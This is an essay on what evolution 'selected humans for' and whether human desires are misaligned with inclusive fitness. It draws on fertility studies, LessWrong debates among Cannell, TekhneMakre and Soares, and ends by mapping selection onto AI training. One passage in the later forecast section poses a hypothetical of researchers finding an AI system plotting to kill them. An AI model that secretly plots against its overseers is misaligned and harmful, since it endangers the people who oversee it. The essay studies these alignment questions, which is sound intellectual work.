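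In the sickle-cell case the transmission term is zero, because a person with one S passes it to half of their children, so the entire change comes from differences between people. Sober and Lewontin's charge is therefore convincing where inheritance is fair, if the aim is to find the cause of the change. It fails for distorters, as they accepted, because a distorter's success within its carrier is a separate process that the fitnesses of organisms do not measure.

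Lloyd thinks that much of the wider dispute comes from treating four questions as one. Someone who asks for the unit of selection may want to know what gets copied, what interacts with the environment as a whole so that copying is unequal, what benefits from selection in the long run, or what ends up with adaptations. Dawkins's case for the gene is mainly about copying and long-run benefit, while many of his critics were asking about interaction. The answers also vary from case to case:

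| Question | Long legs in wolves | The t haplotype in mice |
|---|---|---|
| What gets copied? | The long-leg allele | The t haplotype |
| What interacts with the environment? | The wolf | Both the sperm and the mouse |
| What benefits in the long run? | The allele, through wolves that leave more pups | The t haplotype, at the expense of the mouse |
| What has the adaptation? | The wolf, which runs faster | The t haplotype, with its poison and antidote |

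So the gene is the unit that gets copied and lasts, whether or not inheritance is fair. It is also the right unit for explaining which variants spread, because a distorter can spread while its carriers do worse. The organism is usually the unit that faces predators, food shortages and disease, and the one that eyes, legs and brains benefit. There are exceptions, such as the poison in a mouse's sperm, where one part of the genome gains at the expense of the rest.

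The sentence "evolution selected humans for X" can be completed in two ways. If it is about which alleles evolution kept, X is an increase in an allele's relative frequency. If it is about what selection shaped human bodies and behaviour to do, X is the organism's inclusive fitness. The known conflicts within the human genome are too small for the two answers to give very different explanations of why people enjoy food or love their children. An allele that encouraged either would normally have spread by helping people or their relatives survive and reproduce.

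## What people want, judged against each unit

An allele that makes parents love their children can spread even if no parent knows what an allele is. A person may want the selection criterion itself, like a man who has read Hamilton and chooses his job, wife and diet for their effects on his inclusive fitness. More commonly, people want proxies for it, such as sweet food, sex, or a child who is doing well. People can also promote the criterion without wanting it or its proxies. If a man moves to a city for a better job, more of his children may survive because the water there is cleaner, but that isn't evidence that he cares about his reproductive success.

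Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, makes a similar point about people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks. They probably have more children on average than people who don't, but counting their children wouldn't show how the mind deals with trucks. Choices are better evidence of motives when a proxy and the criterion favor different options. Someone who still enjoys a sweetener after learning that it has no calories wanted sweetness rather than nourishment.

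### Survival, children and kin

If evolution selected humans for the survival and reproduction of organisms, human motives match that goal fairly well. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, most people want children, and parents will do a great deal to protect them. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala lists separate desires to have sex, to have children, and to look after children, including other people's. The desire for sex alone would not have been enough, because newborns die without care. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. The other 78% had or wanted them, though some of the parents may not have planned to.

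Sotala also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that humans departed from evolution's criterion only recently, with a burst of technology such as contraception. People limited their families long before that, often by infanticide. Sotala quotes figures from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them until well into their teens. Farmers' children start work much earlier, and farmers have larger families.

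Sotala concludes that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism still works as it always did. On this view, modern parents are behaving like foragers again, as the economist Robin Hanson has suggested.

But having fewer children can raise fitness in one environment and lower it in another. Suppose a forager can have seven children who each have a 30% chance of growing up, or four who each have a 60% chance. She leaves 2.1 adult offspring on average in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so she does better with four. In a rich country, where nearly every child survives, a couple who could raise four children but stop at two leave about half as many adult offspring as they could have. People may well decide how many children to have in the same way their ancestors did, but the result is now much worse for their fitness. One commenter under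 the essay replied with roughly this argument. Sotala accepted it and objected only to the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what evolution selected for.

Symons adds that people in industrial societies know they could have many more children. They have seen couples of ordinary means raise very large families, but few want to do the same. Natural selection favours the variants that leave more offspring, so by this measure people are right to want children but want far too few.

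### Grace's argument from existence

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023) defends humans by using a broader criterion than the spread of genes. Grace writes that if people cared about spreading their genes, families in this rich age would have fifty children. But selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools, and even rocks at the bottom of mountains. Grace thinks humans are doing astonishingly well by that standard because they may spread to other galaxies, but also sees a large chance that they will destroy themselves first.

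This has several weaknesses as an argument about motives. One commenter objected that it is group selection under another name, since no term in the Price equation rewards total existence. Another pointed out that most people want to make something that lasts, such as music, children or a mausoleum, but this is usually one desire among many and often a means to status.

A third commenter noted that surviving and gaining resources help with almost any long-term goal. A civilisation devoted entirely to chess would also want to last and to colonise the galaxy, so its wish to survive would be weak evidence that it had inherited any goal from selection. Almost nothing can fail the criterion, which is also a problem. The commenter who mentioned mausoleums remarked that even a universe that has run out of usable energy is a very persistent pattern.

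### Soares's thought experiments

People are less aligned with evolution's goals if the criterion is the spread of their genes. Soares proposed three imaginary choices to show that humans do not want inclusive genetic fitness, and each removes something different.

In one thought experiment by Soares, somebody offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module. That enjoyment may once have helped people settle in safe places with plenty of food, and the module would do the same job by calculation, with more foresight. In case potential partners prefer people who enjoy art, the offer includes an adjustment to your attractiveness that exactly cancels the loss. Your fitness would be at least as high as before, so anyone who wanted only fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, as most people probably would, because they value beauty for its own sake, even if they also value children.

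Soares also imagines children who are about to move from their bodies to silicon, and asks whether their parents would protest that this destroyed almost everything of value. If what the parents wanted was for their children to have genomes, the move would be nearly as bad as the children's deaths. Soares expects the parents to go on loving them, and he and Yudkowsky expect the same in their example of a child whose DNA doctors replace. Both examples are good evidence that parental love, once it exists, does not depend on DNA. But the parents in them already know the child, so the examples are weaker evidence about what people want when they are still deciding whether to have a child, and with whom.

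The harshest offer is to die now and have something else use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who wanted only to spread their genes should accept, but you would lose your life, your friends and any pleasure in raising a family. The offer tests whether the success of your genes would be enough by itself. Fear of death might explain a refusal, but Soares says he would gladly accept a similar exchange for something that pursued his own ideals. He would expect that replacement to bring him back to life, though, which weakens the comparison. Parents who would die to save a child are better evidence that people can accept death for something they value enough.

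Soares concedes that evolution has probably already found any small change to human psychology that would greatly increase fitness, so humans may be close to the best that selection could easily have produced. That would be a point in favour of the design, but people could still refuse all three offers.

### Adoption and sperm donation

Adoption is a real choice that tests the same thing. Adoptive parents may spend twenty years and much of their income on a child who shares no more of their alleles than a stranger would. Other animals also care for unrelated young. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness*, a LessWrong post, mentions that a hen will raise ducklings if someone swaps her eggs. But the hen can't tell that the ducklings aren't hers, whereas adoptive parents usually know that the child isn't genetically theirs and love the child anyway.

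People who think humans are aligned with evolution's goals reply that most couples turn to adoption only after trying to have a child of their own. This suggests a preference for genetic children, but couples may also want the experience of pregnancy, a child who resembles them, or a newborn without a long legal process.

Sperm donation is the opposite case, because it gives a man offspring without the work of raising them. Ten such children would carry, on average, five copies of a rare allele he has, compared with one copy in two children raised at home. Yet in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre observes that men are rarely very interested in donating. A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* suggests that men who matched the criterion more closely would pay their life savings to donate.

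Few men feel an urge to donate to sperm banks, because the banks are too recent for selection to have produced one. But a man who wanted above all to spread his genes wouldn't need such an urge, because he could work out that donating would help. A few prolific donors do seem to want something close to this.

TekhneMakre also imagines a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre. Judged by relative allele frequency, this would be a complete victory, since only TekhneMakre's alleles would be left. TekhneMakre feels revulsion at the idea and expects others would too. Cannell replied that selection depends on whether an individual reproduces, not why. But a person's report of what they want is evidence about their motives, even if their genes are doing well.

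These cases do not all distinguish the organism from the gene:

| Choice | Offspring of one's own | Spread of one's alleles | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a genetic child | More | More | Most people want to |
| Donating sperm | More | More | Few men are keen |
| Adopting an unrelated child | No more | No more | Some people want to |
| Moving one's children to silicon, without genes | No fewer | Fewer | Soares expects parents to go on loving them |
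| Being replaced by something that spreads one's genes | More | More | Soares expects people to refuse |

The two middle columns differ only for the move to silicon. Reluctance to donate sperm is as much evidence against a desire for biological offspring as it is against a desire to spread genes. Most people seem to want to raise children and have a lasting relationship with them. When they look well aligned with the reproduction of organisms, that is partly because the word "reproduction" makes most people think of family life, even though children a donor never knows count equally.

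### Wanting descendants without the concept of a gene

Cannell objects to a test that nobody could have passed before biologists coined the term "inclusive fitness" in 1964. Cannell thinks an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin already wanted what evolution selected for. Cannell also mentions the nobles of the past, who often talked about bloodlines and legacies.

People can want something without having the modern concept of it, as they wanted water long before chemists discovered what it was made of. Whether the Sumerian wanted fitness depends on what he would have chosen if his family's success and his genes' success had conflicted. He might have learned that his favourite son was another man's, or had the chance to father ten children in distant cities whom he would never meet. If he would have disowned the son and preferred the ten strangers to two children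 at home, he wanted something very close to fitness. If not, he wanted his family to flourish, which happened to increase his fitness in most of the situations he met. We can't ask him, and different Sumerians would probably have answered differently.

Care for children and kin is much closer to an organism's inclusive fitness than to the relative frequency of an allele. Pride in a long bloodline is further from both. The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich points out in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that a person's genetic contribution to each descendant halves every generation and is one part in 32 by the fifth. He quotes Dawkins's remark that Elizabeth II was descended from William the Conqueror but quite probably had none of his genes. A duke proud of an ancestor twenty generations back cares about descent, or perhaps about a name and a title, which an adopted heir could carry on just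 as well.

In the same discussion, Cannell said he hoped people would eventually do something other than be fruitful and multiply forever. A commenter replied that this hope was misalignment. Cannell agreed that he was somewhat misaligned if the criterion meant literal DNA molecules, but added that he was having children.

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, Peralice argues that most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and behaviour. Peralice says this amounts to wanting their genes to spread, because selection works on heritable variants, not on molecules.

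But most of the traits people share with their descendants are common to all humans. Suppose a woman hopes that in a thousand years there will still be people who laugh, tell stories and have two hands. Strangers' descendants would satisfy this hope just as well as her own would. When everyone has the same allele, its relative frequency is already 100%, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Her hope is for humanity to survive, and it gives her no reason to prefer her own genetic variants to anyone else's.

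Peralice's claim is stronger for traits that differ between families. Some parents are delighted that a baby has its grandmother's eyes. But suppose a treatment could prevent most genetic diseases by replacing thousands of the parents' variants while keeping the family's looks and temperament. Parents who accepted it would show that they cared more about the resemblance than about the inherited variants. Many might accept, though a thought experiment cannot establish how many.

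The distinction also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's example of replacing a child's DNA. If the new machinery carried the parents' variants and passed them on to grandchildren, the parents would lose only the DNA molecule, and peralice's reply would succeed. If the grandchildren would inherit none of those variants, parents who accepted the replacement would be giving up what selection works on. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the child's personality stays the same, but that doesn't settle which case applies.

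### Why selection builds proxies

In 1988, Robin Dunbar suggested that varied social behaviour might follow from a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity. Symons replied that a mind with only this rule would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win". That instruction gives the aim of the game but doesn't determine which move to make.

A mind needs rules about things it can detect. Symons cites Margie Profet's hypothesis that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo from toxins in plants and bacteria. A pregnant woman can taste that a leaf is bitter, but she can't tell how eating it will affect her number of grandchildren. Like a squirrel's urge to hide nuts, the aversion can work without any understanding of what it is for.

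Symons's chess comparison needs some updating, because programs such as AlphaZero have since become very strong at chess with winning as their only reward. But AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, while a woman lives once and learns how many grandchildren she has when it is too late to change much. AlphaZero also learned to evaluate positions long before the end of a game, and it uses those evaluations as proxies for winning.

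Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, explain why proxies can stop working. An organism's genome is fixed at conception, and the organism's future surroundings cannot have influenced the selection that shaped that genome. Its adaptations therefore suit the past, and they raise fitness now only as far as the present resembles the past in the relevant ways. Tooby and Cosmides also call it a seductive error to treat evolution's "goal" as the organism's. Selection involves feedback, which looks a little like goal-seeking, so people confuse the process that built the mind with the mind itself. In their view, organisms execute adaptations rather than strive to maximise fitness. Someone who salts an egg, for example, is acting on a taste for salt, whether or not the salt raises her fitness.

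Smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, shows how far such behaviour can depart from fitness. Symons reports that about half the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked home the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, although richer men were more likely to obtain wives. Symons sees no reason to have expected smoking to be adaptive, because outsiders introduced these drugs recently. Anyone who thinks that people strive for fitness, however, has to look for a hidden benefit in it.

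Proxies may still be the best design available. Cannell argues that a brain running on 20 watts could not calculate the consequences of every action for its genes, and that a brain guided by a mixture of proxies leaves more descendants than one that tries to. If he is right, we should expect selection for fitness to produce minds that don't pursue fitness directly.

Ignorance of genetics cannot be the whole explanation, however. People have been able to count grandchildren for thousands of years, and their number is a much better guide to fitness than a good meal. Yet most people have never made having many grandchildren their overriding aim. Peralice suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left less time and energy for maintaining a community and learning about the surroundings, which helped children survive. This is plausible, but peralice admits it is the most speculative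 part of the post. Another possible reason is the long delay before anyone has grandchildren.

### Stanovich on persons and their genes

If people want proxies, they have no obvious reason to give them up when the proxies stop serving their genes. Stanovich bases a view of human freedom on this in *The Robot's Rebellion*. He adopts Dawkins's picture of organisms as robots that carry genes around, and argues that most people wrongly think genes exist to make copies of people, when people exist because they were good at getting genes copied. But humans can reason about their own goals and reject those that serve only their genes, which is the rebellion in the title.

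Prospect's *What drives the human*, a review of the book, explains that Stanovich calls behaviour evolutionarily rational if it serves the interests of the genes, and instrumentally rational if it achieves the person's goals. The two often coincide, because genes usually do better if the person lives at least long enough to raise children, but they also often diverge, partly because people no longer live in the surroundings in which they evolved. A couple who use contraception because they want to travel may be acting irrationally in the evolutionary sense, but their choice is instrumentally rational because it helps them do what they want.

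A person's own goals are harder to identify. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview about 20 years after the book, Stanovich stands by its analysis and says that both genes and memes, ideas that spread by being copied from mind to mind, have planted goals in people's automatic responses. To pursue their own goals, people must step back, imagine alternatives and criticise their desires. The standards they use for this also come from genes and culture, but a goal's origin does not determine whether it belongs to the person. Someone who loves music after careful reflection has no reason to disown it just because selection helped to produce that love.

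Stanovich's conflict between a person and her genes is different from the conflict between a segregation distorter and its carrier. When a distorter spreads, one allele gains while the organism's reproduction suffers. When a woman decides to paint instead of having children, all her alleles lose the same chance of being passed on. So her goals conflict with the selection criterion whether one states it for the organism or for the gene.

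## How many descendants people have, and whether persons or the species should be judged

The woman who paints instead of having children leaves no descendants, whatever her reasons. Cannell thinks evolution's work should be judged only by results like this, and that the results for humanity as a whole are a triumph. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he counts copies of genes and gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of more than 10,000.

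### The human population and its rivals

Current figures support his claim. About 8.3 billion people are alive. Conservationists estimate that the seven other great ape species range from about 800 Tapanuli orangutans to about 300,000 western gorillas, with an average of roughly 100,000. People outnumber the average species by 83,000 to one and western gorillas by nearly 28,000 to one. The comparison slightly overstates human success, because people have hunted apes and cut down their forests. If a typical ape species would have numbered a million without human interference, the ratio would still be 8,300 to one, slightly under four orders of magnitude.

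Cannell overstates the case when he adds that humans have probably had the fastest rise in fitness of any species ever. In 1859 a landowner released about two dozen rabbits in Australia, and by 1950 the country had about 600 million. The rabbits didn't plan this growth. They had plenty of grass and few predators. A population explosion can therefore reflect a species' circumstances much more than what its members want.

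Cannell also says that humans succeed by any reasonable measure, but the winner depends heavily on what one counts:

| What one counts | What comes first |
|---|---|
| Individuals | *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ cells |
| Total mass | Plants, mainly trees |
| Energy flowing through living bodies | Algae and grasses |
| Number of species in the group | Beetles, with about 400,000 named species |
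| Energy controlled, including fuel and electricity | Humans |

Each measure favours a certain kind of organism. Counting individuals favours tiny organisms, since a given amount of food can support more of them, while counting mass favours trees, which compete for light by growing tall. A commenter under Cannell's essay proposed the total body mass of a species. Cattle exceed humans on that measure, but only because people breed them for food. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one for the same reason.

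The number of descendant species is an especially awkward measure for Cannell. He argued that species are replicators because some leave more descendant species than others, and *Homo sapiens* has so far left none.

None of this affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people do not want what selection favoured. Pointing out that evolution also produced trees and bacteria doesn't answer that claim, because the existence of 10²⁸ bacteria has no effect on how many children a couple has or why. Humans are the interesting case because they can understand the selection criterion and still decline to pursue it, and they would be just as interesting if there were only a million of them. The choice of measure matters more to Cannell, whose argument depends on how well humans score. He can reply that humans do fairly well by most of these measures and don't need to come first.

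### Persons or the species

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre points out that "humans" can mean individual people or humanity as a whole. TekhneMakre judges individuals, because nearly all the selection that shaped human brains came from some members of the lineage leaving more descendants than others. On this view, the question is whether a person leaves as many descendants as her opportunities allow, and many people obviously do not.

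Cannell calls this irrelevant and would judge the species instead. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce at all, and he thinks perhaps fewer than half of men do. Selection works by trying many variants at once and discarding most of them, so individual failures are part of the process.

TekhneMakre replies that it matters whether an individual could have reproduced by trying. A male elephant seal may spend years fighting for access to females, lose every fight and die without offspring. A healthy man with a good income may have a vasectomy at 25 because he likes to travel. Neither leaves offspring, but the seal did everything it could to reproduce. Cannell regards both an early death and a decision not to have children as organ failures that differ only in which organ failed.

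Selection does treat the seal and the man alike, but the two cases are very different evidence about what each of them was pursuing.

Cannell has a better argument for judging the species: a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is not, if individual errors cancel. Suppose that couples in some country would leave the most descendants by having four children, but half of them have two and the other half have six. Every couple has missed the best number, but the average is exactly right. If all the couples have two, however, averaging doesn't help, because they have all missed in the same direction. Errors in rich countries are mostly of this second kind, since a great many couples have fewer children than would maximise their descendants and very few have more.

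It is also hard to say what humanity as a whole wants. Governments sometimes pay people to have children, but usually to support pensions or fill armies. TekhneMakre observes that humanity isn't trying to increase the number of DNA copies any more than most individuals are.

### A high score and a large shortfall

Cannell accepts that one cannot directly measure how well brains agree with selection, because what brains pursue is complicated and varies from person to person. He proposes to measure the effects instead. Let W₀ be the world of 10,000 years ago and W_T the world today. Let B rank possible worlds by what human brains pursue and E rank them by human fitness. Then

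W_T = opt(W₀, B)

E(W_T) = large

The first line means that people have spent 10,000 years changing the world in the direction their brains favour. The second means that the result scores very well on fitness, although nobody was aiming for fitness. Cannell concludes that any misalignment between B and E must have had small effects.

The conclusion depends on what "large" is compared with. Suppose the world scored 1 on fitness 10,000 years ago, scores 1,000 today, and would have scored 100,000 if people had always pursued fitness. Then the score has risen a thousandfold, but people have still missed 99% of what was possible. A high score shows that the misalignment was not fatal, but the shortfall could still be any size.

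One commenter guessed that humanity's future will achieve about 1% of what it could by evolution's criterion, and called that a failure. Cannell thought this standard was odd. He said the largest possible fortune might be $100 trillion, but nobody calls the world's richest people failures at being wealthy because they have only $100 billion.

That is a fair point about success but a weaker one about goals. If a woman with $100 billion had turned down several easy chances to make far more, she would still be extremely rich, but we would conclude that she cared about things besides money. TekhneMakre is making the same kind of claim about humans and their genes.

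TekhneMakre also thinks that Cannell mistakes a by-product of what people do for something they want. People develop technology for many reasons, it gives them power, and for a while that power results in more copies of their DNA. To find out what people want, one should look at what they do once they no longer need to gather power for other ends.

In country after country, people have been having fewer children. As a country develops, its death rate usually falls first and its birth rate falls later, a sequence demographers call the demographic transition. According to the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, women worldwide have about 2.25 children each, down from about 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population stable where nearly every child survives. South Korea's rate was 0.72 in 2023. If that rate lasted,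 each generation would be about a third the size of the one before.

So the human population reached eight billion mainly because far fewer people died young, not because people used their new wealth to have bigger families. This supports TekhneMakre only up to a point, because parents want their children to live and have always worked hard to keep them alive. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* reports a suggestion that, through most of human history, reproductive success depended more on how many of a woman's children survived than on how many she bore. If so, selection strongly favoured wanting children to survive, and much of the population growth came from people getting better at keeping them alive. "By-product" describes the growth from, say, cheap fertiliser better than the growth from parents boiling water and vaccinating babies.

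### Whether small families lead to more descendants later

All this assumes that people who have fewer children end up with fewer descendants, which some evolutionary researchers have doubted. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and if the advantage passes down the generations, a small family might eventually have more descendants than a large one. Modern couples would then be maximising their fitness without knowing it.

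Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues tested this idea in 1995 with data on about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The children of men with small families had more education and higher incomes. But they did not have enough extra children of their own to make up for being fewer, so these men had fewer grandchildren.

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) followed families for longer. It started with 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009. By then the grandchildren's generation was complete and many great-grandchildren had been born. The study traced 96% of the original group, which resembled the Swedish population in its fertility and infant deaths.

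Goodman and colleagues combined the generations by estimating how many more children each living descendant would have at Swedish birth and death rates, multiplying this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and adding up the results. A grandchild who could expect 1.2 more children would add 0.3, since relatedness to a grandchild is ¼. The total is roughly the number of times living descendants will pass on the person's genes.

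The original group had 1.7 children each on average. The total rose in a straight line with the number of children, across the whole range. If small families led to more descendants later, the total should have peaked at some moderate number of children and then fallen. The number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in the total, and the number of grandchildren for 94%.

Growing up in a small family brought educational and economic benefits, but these did not lead to more descendants. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The benefits were greatest in families that were already well off, and some were still present in the original parents' great-grandchildren.

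Families of higher social position also had their children later, so at any given family size they had fewer great-grandchildren by 2009. Goodman and colleagues explain that having children early is not necessarily the better strategy in a shrinking population, because a lineage with shorter generations shrinks faster. If two lineages each shrink by 20% per generation, after 100 years the one with 25-year generations has gone through four generations and is at 41% of its original size, while the one with 30-year generations is at 48%.

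The Swedish data come from one region and include no genetic measurements. People who have large families may be healthier or otherwise different from those who have small ones, so a couple who had two children would not necessarily have doubled their descendants by having four. Even so, a small family would need a large hidden advantage to leave more descendants than a large one, and researchers looked for such an advantage in both New Mexico and Sweden and found none.

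The Dogon, farmers in Mali, come much closer to the number of children that selection would favour. In 2002 Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie estimated that a Dogon woman would have the most surviving children, about 4.1, if she gave birth 10.5 times. With more births than that, so many children died that fewer survived. The most common number of births was 10, according to *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People*, so these women have almost as many surviving children as they can. They also seem to want large families. When condoms and cheap hormonal contraceptives became available in 2010, there was no demand for them in rural areas.

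But the Dogon may be unusual. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reviews studies of populations with high birth and death rates. Only one found that the largest families had fewer surviving children than slightly smaller ones. In the others, children in large families were often more likely to die, but each extra birth still raised the expected number of survivors. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* also counted grandchildren, using church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland. The gain from each extra birth shrank as the family grew, but only among landless families, not those that owned land.

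Such comparisons are hard to interpret because cause can run in both directions. Wealthy parents can afford to have more children and also to look after each one better, which hides the disadvantages of a large family. But parents who lose a baby may have another to replace it, which makes large families look more dangerous than they are.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that birth rates in these societies depended more on food, workload, breastfeeding and marriage than on parents weighing the number of their children against each child's prospects. A hungry or overworked woman is less likely to conceive, and breastfeeding usually delays the next pregnancy. This complicates Sotala's comparison of modern parents with foragers, because there is little evidence that fewer births generally left foragers with more descendants.

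Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, offer an explanation for the change. Among foragers, nearly all wealth is food, and a well-fed woman conceives again sooner after each birth, so greater wealth leads to more children without any decision on her part. Money in a bank does not affect ovulation this way. People also still respond to how much children gain from learning skills, which was a good guide to investing in them when the skills were hunting and gathering. Where wages depend on education, the same response leads parents to have fewer children, spend more on each, and start later because they are busy with their own training.

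Some people start too late and have fewer children than they wanted. That part of the shortfall is bad luck or bad planning, much like the elephant seal's lost fights, so TekhneMakre cannot count it as evidence of what people want. But most of these people wanted about two children, far fewer than they could have had.

### Sperm donors as a measure of what is possible

A man can fall much further short of the number of children he could have than a woman can. In 2023 a Dutch court barred a man from donating sperm to any more families after he had fathered at least 550 children, about 240 times the world average of 2.25.

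In the dialogue with TekhneMakre, Cannell cites such men as evidence that some humans strongly pursue inclusive fitness. Some go to great trouble to donate for little or no money, and others break the law. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on patients and fathered more than 90 children. TekhneMakre agrees that Cline and the most prolific donors probably count, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are very rare. TekhneMakre's best-known candidate is Genghis Khan, and TekhneMakre takes people's revulsion at that example as a sign of what they really care about.

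The two also disagree about Elon Musk, who has more than a dozen known children. Cannell thinks Musk shows how the brain normally works, because he is on course for very high inclusive fitness without seeming to aim at it. TekhneMakre grants that Musk, like kings who had many children, is evidence that something in people tracks how many offspring they have, but argues that a man with his money could presumably have thousands of children if he actually tried, for example by donating sperm, so a dozen is closer to none than to the maximum.

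However, men could not all match the Dutch donor at once, because each child has only one father. If all men donated as often as they could, the average man would still have no more children than women's pregnancies allowed. One man can have 550 children when hardly anyone competes with him. That figure is the right one for judging an individual man's choices, because most men could have tried the same thing and did not, but it would be an absurd target for humanity.

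For a whole population, the limit is the number of children that women can bear and families can raise. Women in rich countries average about 1.5 children. If they had 10 each, like the Dogon, and nearly all the children survived, the next generation would be six or seven times as large. Pregnancy and childcare would take up much of their adult lives, which few women would want, but a woman who put her fitness above everything else would do it anyway.

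### The past record and the forecast

When TekhneMakre said that technology had *temporarily* produced more copies of human DNA, Cannell objected to the word because it implied that humanity will die out or give up DNA. He thinks that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would be reasoning in a circle if they used the expected catastrophe as evidence that evolution failed. In his view, only what has already happened counts as evidence, and so far humans have multiplied.

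He is right about the circularity, but TekhneMakre does not need the catastrophe, because people's present intentions are also part of the historical record. Cannell conceded a similar point in the comments on his essay. A commenter asked whether it would be evidence, before anyone had died, if researchers looked inside an AI system and found it plotting to kill them. Cannell agreed that it would, because the researchers would have observed the plot rather than predicted it. In the same way, a survey observes a couple's present intentions when they say they want no more than two children.

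Some forecasts of population decline don't involve AI. The United Nations' 2024 projections have the world's population reaching about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly falling. These projections are based on birth and death rates and don't assume a catastrophe, though they could be wrong, as long-range population forecasts often are.

Cannell's position is also circular. He writes that a failure of alignment must end in the extinction of the species, "or it wasn't an alignment failure, period". Every species now alive passes this test, whatever its members want. People would pass even if they had no interest in children but kept having them by accident. TekhneMakre asked whether misalignment was even possible on this view.

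Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, there should be traces of others that became intelligent and then vanished, such as ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. He grants that humans could not have observed their own extinction, so their survival proves little, but he thinks the absence of such ruins is some evidence against this tendency.

The absence of ruins is weaker evidence than he suggests, because one would expect it whether or not intelligence is dangerous to a species. As one commenter replied, there would also be no ruins if high intelligence hardly ever evolved, or if intelligent species soon stopped being biological. Nothing suggests that any animal before humans could have built a city.

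Another commenter described the disagreement in terms of two possible worlds. In one, human drives lead to many descendants only while life resembles the past and human power is limited. In the other, they do so however much life and human power change. The commenter believed we live in the first world, because rich and educated people have fewer children and spend their money on things like yachts. Cannell replied that the conditions in which humans evolved ended about 10,000 years ago, with farming, and that the population has exploded since. He added that he would call the first world a partial success even if only a few million humans remained in it.

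Those 10,000 years are a weaker test than they sound, because for nearly all of that time the drives still led to their old results. People who wanted sex had babies, and people who gained land or cattle could usually feed more children. Reliable contraception, a choice of careers and near certainty that one's children would survive became widespread only in the past few generations. That period is the relevant test, and so far the results favour the first world.

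Natural selection might still correct the shortfall. Several commenters on Cannell's essay argued that people who don't want children leave none, so future generations will descend from those who do. TekhneMakre accepts that selection could in time produce people who pursue fitness more deliberately, and that this may already be happening. Selection has not stopped. Goodman and colleagues report that people who have their first child earlier leave more offspring, which is one of the most consistent findings in both traditional and modern societies. They also cite research on American women that found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure.

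How long a correction would take depends on how parents pass on the desire for children. Suppose a religious community makes up 1% of a country and its women have four children each, while other women have 1.6. If every child stays in the community, it will make up half the population after five generations, or about 140 years. A commenter doubted that this would happen, because children can leave and no community has completely avoided the fall in birth rates that comes with economic development.

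A genetic change would be harder to undo but much slower. An allele might make people slightly keener to have children, so that each copy raises its carrier's number of surviving offspring by 5%, which is strong selection by the usual standards. It would still need about 94 generations, or some 2,600 years, to rise from a frequency of 1% to 50%. By comparison, South Korea's birth rate fell from about six children per woman to less than one in roughly 60 years.

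## How the choice of unit changes the comparison with AI training

The argument from evolution uses humans to make predictions about AI systems, so it has to match each part of human evolution to a part of AI training. Natural selection usually stands for training, and the brain for the trained system. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares natural selection and the brain to the two algorithms used in training an AI to play Pac-Man. The outer algorithm edits the inner one, which chooses the moves. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

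This leaves out the programmers, who decided that the AI should play Pac-Man. Whether anything in evolution corresponds to them depends on how one describes what evolution selected humans for:

| | Training an AI system | Evolution, if only the spread of genes counts | Evolution, if someone wanted organisms to survive and reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs? | The developers | Nobody | An imaginary designer |
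| What is the criterion? | A loss or reward function | Whether an allele's relative frequency rises | Whether an allele's relative frequency rises |
| What does the process modify? | The network's parameters | The mix of alleles in a population | The mix of alleles in a population |
| What acts? | The trained system | A person | A person |
| What does it want? | Often unclear | Good food, sex, friends, children | Good food, sex, friends, children |

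The two columns on evolution differ only in the top row. The imaginary designer makes explicit what people seem to assume when they say that evolution "wanted" humans to survive and have children. Adding her changes which facts count as failures of alignment, though the facts about genes and people stay the same.

### Outer and inner alignment under each description

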